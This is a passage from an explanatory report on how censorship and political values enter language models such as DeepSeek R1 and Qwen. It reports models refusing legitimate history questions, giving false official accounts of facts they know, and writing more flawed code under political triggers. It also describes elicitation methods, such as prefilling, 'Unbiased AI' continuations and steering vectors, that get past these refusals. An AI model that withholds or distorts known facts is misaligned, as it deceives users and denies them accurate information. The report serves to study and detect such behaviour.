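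Little of R1's censorship passed to the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They censored at most 0.3 percent of the same questions. However, Naseh and colleagues could transfer the censorship deliberately with a few dozen training examples.

Separate evidence suggests that post-training changed how Alibaba's Qwen2.5 handles politically sensitive questions about China. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the pretrained model with the post-trained version. The researchers adjusted the pretrained model until its internal activity matched the other version's on harmless text, but the two still differed sharply on the China questions. The same procedure produced no such difference in Llama 2. These results are not evidence that Alibaba intended the change.

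### Facts the models still have

If post-training taught a model to withhold facts, the model should still contain them. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 fully answered almost 98 percent of the censored questions once they had induced it to reason first. R1 also summarised and translated articles that Chinese censors had deleted, with no sign of censorship. Direct questions, rather than sensitive words alone, seem to trigger its censorship.

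In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. Because a full answer could still be wrong, they checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts, which they had taken from an uncensored American model and verified with a second American model.

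The smaller Qwen3 model correctly stated 26 percent of these facts over ten attempts at each question. After further training on general examples of honesty, the figure rose to 73 percent. The examples had nothing to do with the sensitive subjects, so the model must have learned the missing facts earlier.

The Qwen3 models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models judged it almost as well as the uncensored one. This is some evidence that slanted data is not the whole explanation, because a model that had learned only the official account should tend to rate that account as true.

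The results also held for much larger models, including a May 2025 version of R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. General methods for encouraging honesty led these models to state more of the facts and fewer falsehoods, but no method eliminated the falsehoods.

The 26 percent isn't typical of Qwen3's political answers, because Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the model tended to answer falsely and few that it always refused. The facts that stayed hidden may be ones the model never learned, learned poorly because it is small, or was still withholding.

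### One question through all three explanations

Suppose Alibaba's website refuses to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The refusal could come from any of the three sources. Naseh and colleagues put this question to QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, and what they saw rules out a filter and missing facts, though not slanted data:

1. **Run the downloaded model.** QwQ still refused. Alibaba's filter can't have caused this refusal, because it wasn't there. If QwQ had answered fully, the website's software would have been the likely cause.
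2. **Read the reasoning.** QwQ recalled that people had gathered in April 1989 to call for reform and to mourn the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, that the government had declared martial law, and that many people had died in the crackdown of 3–4 June. It then decided that it couldn't discuss the subject. The pretraining data can't have lacked the facts.
3. **Test the pretrained version.** If it readily continues an encyclopaedia entry with an account of the killings, post-training caused the refusal. If it tends to give the official account or break off, slanted data may have contributed.

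*R1dacted* doesn't report the third test. Even so, post-training is by far the most likely cause, because slanted data would explain a favourable account of the crackdown better than a refusal to discuss it.

Asking the question in both English and Chinese would add little here, because a difference between the answers could come from the data, the model or the filter. If the service had blocked the question at input, as four of the five services did in Chinese, its traffic would also have revealed nothing about the model.

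The downloaded version of QwQ clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, most of them about Tiananmen, but the same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website. So QwQ's refusals on Tiananmen were in its weights, while most of the website's refusals on other subjects probably came from the software around the model. Researchers therefore have to identify the cause separately for each answer or subject.

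### How far the shares can be separated

No study has measured how much of the censorship in any commercial service comes from the data, from post-training and from filters. A few results set rough limits on these shares, each for one system or one kind of evasion.

In 1,200 tests of DeepSeek's live service, Ablove and colleagues recorded 230 blocks and 36 stock refusals that appear to have come from the model itself. The refusals used the same wording as those from the downloaded R1. By that count, filters caused 86 percent of the visible failures to answer. But the model might have refused some of the blocked questions anyway, and the count leaves out reframing, which was much more common than refusal in the downloaded R1's answers.

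Filters explain less of the difference for Kimi K3, a 2026 model. Quelle and colleagues found that when asked to write posts, it complied 64 percentage points less often if the posts were based on claims critical of China than if they were based on harmless claims. Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 requests (27.5 percent) with an error code, which can account for at most 43 percent of that gap (27.5/64). The rest must come from the model or from a filter that returned no error code.

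The training data's share of the censorship is the hardest to measure. Someone would have to train a large model twice, once with the state media and once without, and keep everything else the same. The Llama experiment is a small and imperfect version of this.

Even a perfect experiment might not produce shares that add up to 100 percent, because two causes can affect the same answer. Suppose a filter would block 40 out of 100 questions and the model would refuse 50, with 30 in both groups. The user gets no answer to 60. Removing only the filter would restore 10 answers, and retraining only the model would restore 20. The other 30 would need both changes. The filter's share of the 60 therefore ranges from 17 to 67 percent, depending on how one counts the overlap.

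For models such as R1, whose pretrained version is public, researchers can already improve on the existing studies by asking the same questions of the pretrained model, the finished model and the official service, in several languages. Comparing the answers would separate the effects of the filter from those of the weights fairly well, provided the service used the same version of the model. It would separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training less well, because a pretrained model often doesn't answer questions directly.

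Network traffic has revealed many of the filters in closed Chinese services, so *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is a little too pessimistic when it argues that outsiders can't see where a closed model's own behaviour ends and the filter begins. But traffic can't show whether a model that refuses was trained to refuse or never learned the answer. Researchers would need the model's weights or the company's training records to find out.

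## How post-training embeds political values

Training records would show how a model learned to evade a question, and the most useful ones would probably come from post-training. At that stage a developer can turn a rule into a habit that no longer depends on anyone repeating the rule. A political value is embedded in a model to the extent that the resulting behaviour passes three tests:

- Independence: it appears when no system prompt asks for it and no filter imposes it.
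- Spread: it extends to questions the developer never trained on.
- Persistence: it survives further training.

A behaviour can be in a model's weights without being broad or hard to remove. America.gov's refusals to say who won the 2020 election appeared and disappeared within about a day, so they probably weren't in the weights. DeepSeek's R1 still evades political questions after users download it, but that alone doesn't show how broad the behaviour is or how hard it is to remove.

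Embedding also differs from knowledge and belief. Here, a model knows a fact if it can state it correctly under some prompt, and R1 knows a lot about subjects it evades. Belief is harder to define for software, but one workable definition is that a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true even when it isn't answering a user's question about it, such as when it grades another model's work. By this definition, the Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues tested didn't believe the official account embedded in their answers, because they could usually recognise those answers as false.

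### From a clause to a habit

China's standards describe much of the process by which written rules can shape a model's behaviour. GB/T 45654-2025, which TC260 manages, requires providers to treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of successful training. A companion standard, *GB/T 45674-2025* (2025), covers annotation, which includes labelling data and writing example answers. Its drafters included research centres of the police ministry and the Beijing police. An earlier draft is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024). Its figures may have changed before the standard took effect in November 2025.

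Under these texts, a company could turn the ban on "harming the national image" into a habit as follows:

1. It writes annotation rules that explain the ban, with examples of risky content and of acceptable replies.
2. Annotators write questions that raise the risk, and a "safe, secure, and reasonable" answer to each.
3. A reviewer approves every item. An arbitrator settles disagreements, and the company discards the whole batch if more than 5 percent of its safety items break the rules.
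4. The company fine-tunes the model on the approved answers.
5. Annotators rank several answers to a question, or pair a good answer with a bad one.
6. The company trains the model to favour the preferred answers.
7. It tests the model again, and uses more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to correct any failures.

The draft recommends that at least 30 percent of fine-tuning annotations concern safety, or at least 30,000 in a set of 100,000. If a company divided 30,000 equally among the 31 risks, about 2,900 would concern subversion, national security and image, or separatism.

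The draft illustrates the method with a harmless question about how to run a red light safely. The good answer explains that doing so is illegal and dangerous, while the bad one advises avoiding cameras and leaving quickly. The draft has no political example, but a company could use the same format for a question about a famine.

The rules also affect training examples unrelated to safety. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a company that finds an inaccurate answer in a batch of these examples must have the batch annotated again, but if it finds illegal content, it must discard the batch. Suppose a contractor delivers 10,000 history answers and a spot check finds one frank paragraph about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The contractor could lose the whole batch, whereas a wrong date would only mean annotating it again. Contractors therefore have a strong reason to leave out anything that might be judged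 illegal.

A company could save money by having a foreign model write the examples. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), also a draft, would require the company to record which model wrote them and filter out risky content. The filtering should keep an American model's frank answers about Tiananmen out of the Chinese model's training data, but the Chinese model might still pick up the American model's style and its opinions on other subjects.

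### One pair of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. For one pair, the training tries to reduce this number:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P₁/R₁) − log(P₂/R₂)])

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected answer. R₁ and R₂ are the probabilities that a frozen copy of the model, made before this stage, gives to the same answers. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

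Suppose the question is what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The preferred answer begins, "The government took firm measures to end a disturbance and restore stability." The rejected one begins, "Troops fired on protesters and killed hundreds of people." Both answers are 100 tokens long, and β is 0.1.

At the start, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. Each training step adjusts the parameters to make the official answer more probable relative to the frank one. Suppose that after many steps each fragment of the official answer has become 16 percent more probable and each fragment of the frank one 14 percent less probable. Over 100 fragments, the logarithms add up to about +14.8 and −15.1. The difference is 29.9. Multiplying it by β gives 2.99, and the loss falls to about 0.05.

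These small changes to each fragment multiply across the whole answer, raising the odds of the official answer relative to the frank one by a factor of about ten trillion. If the frank answer had been a million times more likely than the official one before training, it would now be ten million times less likely.

The same calculation would have trained the model to give the frank answer if the annotator had preferred it, because nothing in the formula refers to China or to the truth. The two answers also have to differ politically for the pair to have much political effect. If both were evasive and the annotator chose the better-written one, the training would mostly improve the model's style.

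### Which stage sets a value

Preference rankings may shape a model's political values less than the example answers it trains on first. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. They asked successive copies of each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o class each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

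Fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, made its answers on immigration 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral, and nearly all of this change came in the first 9 percent of the training steps. Training on another dataset, Alpaca, hardly changed neutrality but made supportive answers 15 points more likely. The models learned these attitudes from the examples, since about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive.

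Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of ranked answers and concluded that this caused "minimal to no" change, which understates some of their results. On climate change, two of the three ranking methods made supportive answers 20 and 27 points more likely, which is more than Alpaca had done on immigration. But most of the shifts were smaller, and the researchers found a good explanation in the datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in length or tone.

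To test that explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the pairs favoured immigration, DPO made supportive answers 53 points more likely. When the pairs opposed it, the model shifted only partway towards opposing it, because fine-tuning had left it with little tendency to do so. Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, produced almost no change in either direction, though it changed the model more when the researchers weakened the penalty.

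China's draft calls for safety pairs in which only the rejected answer contains forbidden content. On political questions, such pairs would often have the contrast that the popular datasets lacked. The approved answers in fine-tuning would probably still shape the model's political values more than these pairs would, especially if the company later used a method with a strong penalty.

The experiment tested small models on opinions, rather than on facts that a government suppresses, so the same stages may not matter equally for censorship. Bhatia and colleagues do cite some support from a much larger model. A 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues found that fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

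### Documents that American developers train in

American companies also write down values and train their models on them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It compares Claude's role in political discussions to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but it should state clear evidence plainly.

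Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers. China's draft calls for the same two kinds of data but assigns most of the judgments to human annotators and reviewers.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes one way to train a model on a written policy. The model first reasons about the relevant safety rules, which are included in its prompt, and then answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so that the behaviour does not depend on the prompt.

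| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The company | The company | State standards bodies, with companies' help |
| Main form | Explanations, with some firm rules | Five values within firm boundaries | 31 risks and numerical tests |
| If aims conflict | Generally safety first, then ethics, company guidelines and helpfulness | Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation | No general ranking |
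| Main cost of ignoring it | Lost trust and customers; possibly a deception case | The same | Difficulty with registration |

Both companies think models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic argues for giving reasons partly because training on a narrow rule can teach a model a broader lesson. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than the user's needs. Political rules carry a similar risk. A model trained to evade questions about 1989 might learn to put any government's reputation ahead of an accurate answer.

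A few employees write values that affect millions of users, though the companies' defenders can point out that anyone may read these documents and choose a competitor's model. The documents' broad language also leaves the model a lot of room for interpretation, and publishing a document doesn't ensure that the model follows it. The Oversight Board found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected some foreign leaders, but that isn't a fair test of the 2026 constitution because Anthropic released the model in 2025.

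### Independence and signals inside the model

The best evidence that censorship doesn't depend entirely on a prompt or filter outside the model comes from changing the model's internal activity directly. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Hannah Cyberey and David Evans studied open-weight models, including some distilled from R1. They found one pattern of activity that separates refusing from complying, and another that goes with "thought suppression", in which the model skips its reasoning. Researchers can add or subtract these patterns in the model's calculations as it writes. Subtracting the second pattern removed censorship.

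The empty reasoning section is probably more a symptom than a cause. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues examined 300 answers from a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, half of them refusals. Reasoning was missing from 96 percent of the refusals, but also from many short, harmless answers and from longer ones that followed the Party's position. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

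This doesn't contradict Cyberey and Evans, because forcing an empty reasoning section reproduces only the visible part of the habit. The internal pattern may also carry the tendency to evade.

### Spread beyond the examples

A strict test of spread requires the training data, to show which questions are new to the model. Rager and colleagues had this data for Tulu 3, an open model whose published safety data covers 36 topics. Their method starts the model's response with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and lets the model continue. The model then writes six requests for each topic it lists, and the method counts the topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time. The method then uses the forbidden topics to search for more.

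The search found about 30 of Tulu 3's 36 topics, and asking the model for a list found 28. On the R1 version, asking for a list missed the Party-related topics, but the search found many of them, including human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship itself. Without DeepSeek's data, the researchers couldn't tell which refusals the company had trained deliberately and which had spread from other examples.

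A change in non-political work is a better sign of spread. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by an American cybersecurity company, tested whether sensitive words made R1 write less secure software. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the company combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in wording and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests. The tasks required no knowledge of Chinese history.

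R1 wrote vulnerable code in about 19 percent of neutral tests, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. When it was asked for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent of its answers had severe flaws. CrowdStrike's headline figure of "up to 50%" is a relative increase. The Tibet result is about eight percentage points above the baseline, a relative increase of about 43 percent.

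That increase could partly be luck. Each variation had 250 tests, so the Tibet result means 68 flawed answers, compared with 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate. If the tests were independent, a single variation would do that badly by chance about once in 1,000 times, but at least one of 121 variations would do so about 11 percent of the time. Repeated runs of the same task are also likely to fail together, which makes extreme results more common. CrowdStrike's report that Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all consistently lowered quality is therefore more convincing than the Tibet figure alone.

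The refusals are stronger evidence. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that R1 refused 45 percent of programming requests related to Falun Gong, although its reasoning contained plans for valid answers. DeepSeek probably didn't write many training examples about software for a banned religious movement. More likely, R1 had learned to react to the subject, even in requests for code.

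The flawed code could have arisen without anyone intending it. In "emergent misalignment", training a model on one narrow bad behaviour causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research suggesting that a broad change can be easier to reach through training, and more stable, than a narrow one. Political training could have damaged R1's coding in a similar way, but the CrowdStrike results don't establish this. The words may also have affected the code because of pretraining.

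Screening training examples one by one may not prevent unwanted generalisation. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass this kind of screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Persistence and removal

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. There's AI For That's *R1 1776*, a directory entry, reports that the project covered about 300 censored topics and 40,000 user prompts. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that human annotators and AI judges then tested the model for evasive answers on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Perplexity described the model as fully "uncensored".

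Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version and found that its refusals depended on how precisely its parameters were stored. At full precision, 16 bits per parameter, it answered questions on all the political topics they checked. When they compressed it to 8 bits, which saves memory, it refused to answer questions on ten groups of topics. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed version skipped its reasoning and apologised that it couldn't answer.

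Rounding may explain this. Suppose the original model had a parameter of 0.500 and Perplexity's retraining moved it to 0.503. If the compressed format can store only 0.50 or 0.51, both values become 0.50 and the retraining has no effect on that parameter. If this happened to enough parameters, the old habit could return. The researchers didn't test this mechanism, but the result suggests that Perplexity had suppressed the habit without fully erasing it.

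One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was running the compressed one on its own service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. An agency that tests a vendor's model could make the same mistake if the vendor later compresses the model to save money.

Casademunt and colleagues used two kinds of example to train Qwen3 to be honest. In some, a system prompt told the model to deceive, but the example answer was honest. In others, the model admitted to an earlier deception. The honesty carried over to political questions, much as evasiveness can carry over to programming.

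Researchers also got Qwen3 to state more facts without retraining it. In one method, they showed the model 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before asking about a sensitive subject. In another, they removed the usual chat format and had it continue a document in which a censored AI's answer is followed by one from an "Unbiased AI". Qwen3 then stated many more facts. Its censorship seems partly tied to the role of chat assistant, which post-training teaches.

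Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ordinary safety refusals, even when the user doesn't intend it, according to a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues cited in *Position*. Trained political behaviour may therefore be no more persistent than other refusals. A government can't count on post-training to control an open-weight model, because others can retrain it. But most users will never retrain a model, so they will still get the original behaviour.

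### Values that nobody chose

Post-training can also give a model political leanings that no one wrote into a rule. The WildChat and Alpaca datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them moved the models' positions on immigration in different directions. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, the model whose answers it contains. A developer who trains on another company's outputs may therefore reproduce that company's caution without having seen its policy.

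Annotators' opinions can have a similar effect, and the usual mathematics can exaggerate them. Suppose annotators see two equally well-written answers on gun control, and 70 percent prefer the one they agree with. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first, DPO would, if it reached its theoretical optimum, leave the odds at

(0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

With β at 1, the model would give the popular answer 70 percent of the time, matching the annotators. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of that answer would rise to about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of the optimum and covers many questions at once, but it can still make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of annotators preferred.

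*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion surveys with the public's. Training on human feedback had moved the answers of OpenAI's early commercial models towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One model's answers expressed approval of President Biden's performance more than 99 percent of the time, although the public was divided. The comparison doesn't show whether annotators' opinions, the company's instructions or the fine-tuning examples caused the shift.

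Reward models can be politically biased even without opinionated annotators. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using data with little political content. The models still tended to score left-leaning policy statements above right-leaning ones, and the tendency was stronger in larger models. The policy statements were about what governments should do, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. The bias may come from associations learned in pretraining or from the style of the true statements.

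In the United States, Executive Order 14319 and the FTC's theory both concern deliberate steering, so neither clearly covers a slant that a company never chose. The Energy Department's contract clause does cover such a slant, because it applies to systematic favouritism whatever the cause. A vendor under that clause would have to look for slant in its reward model as well as in its written policies.
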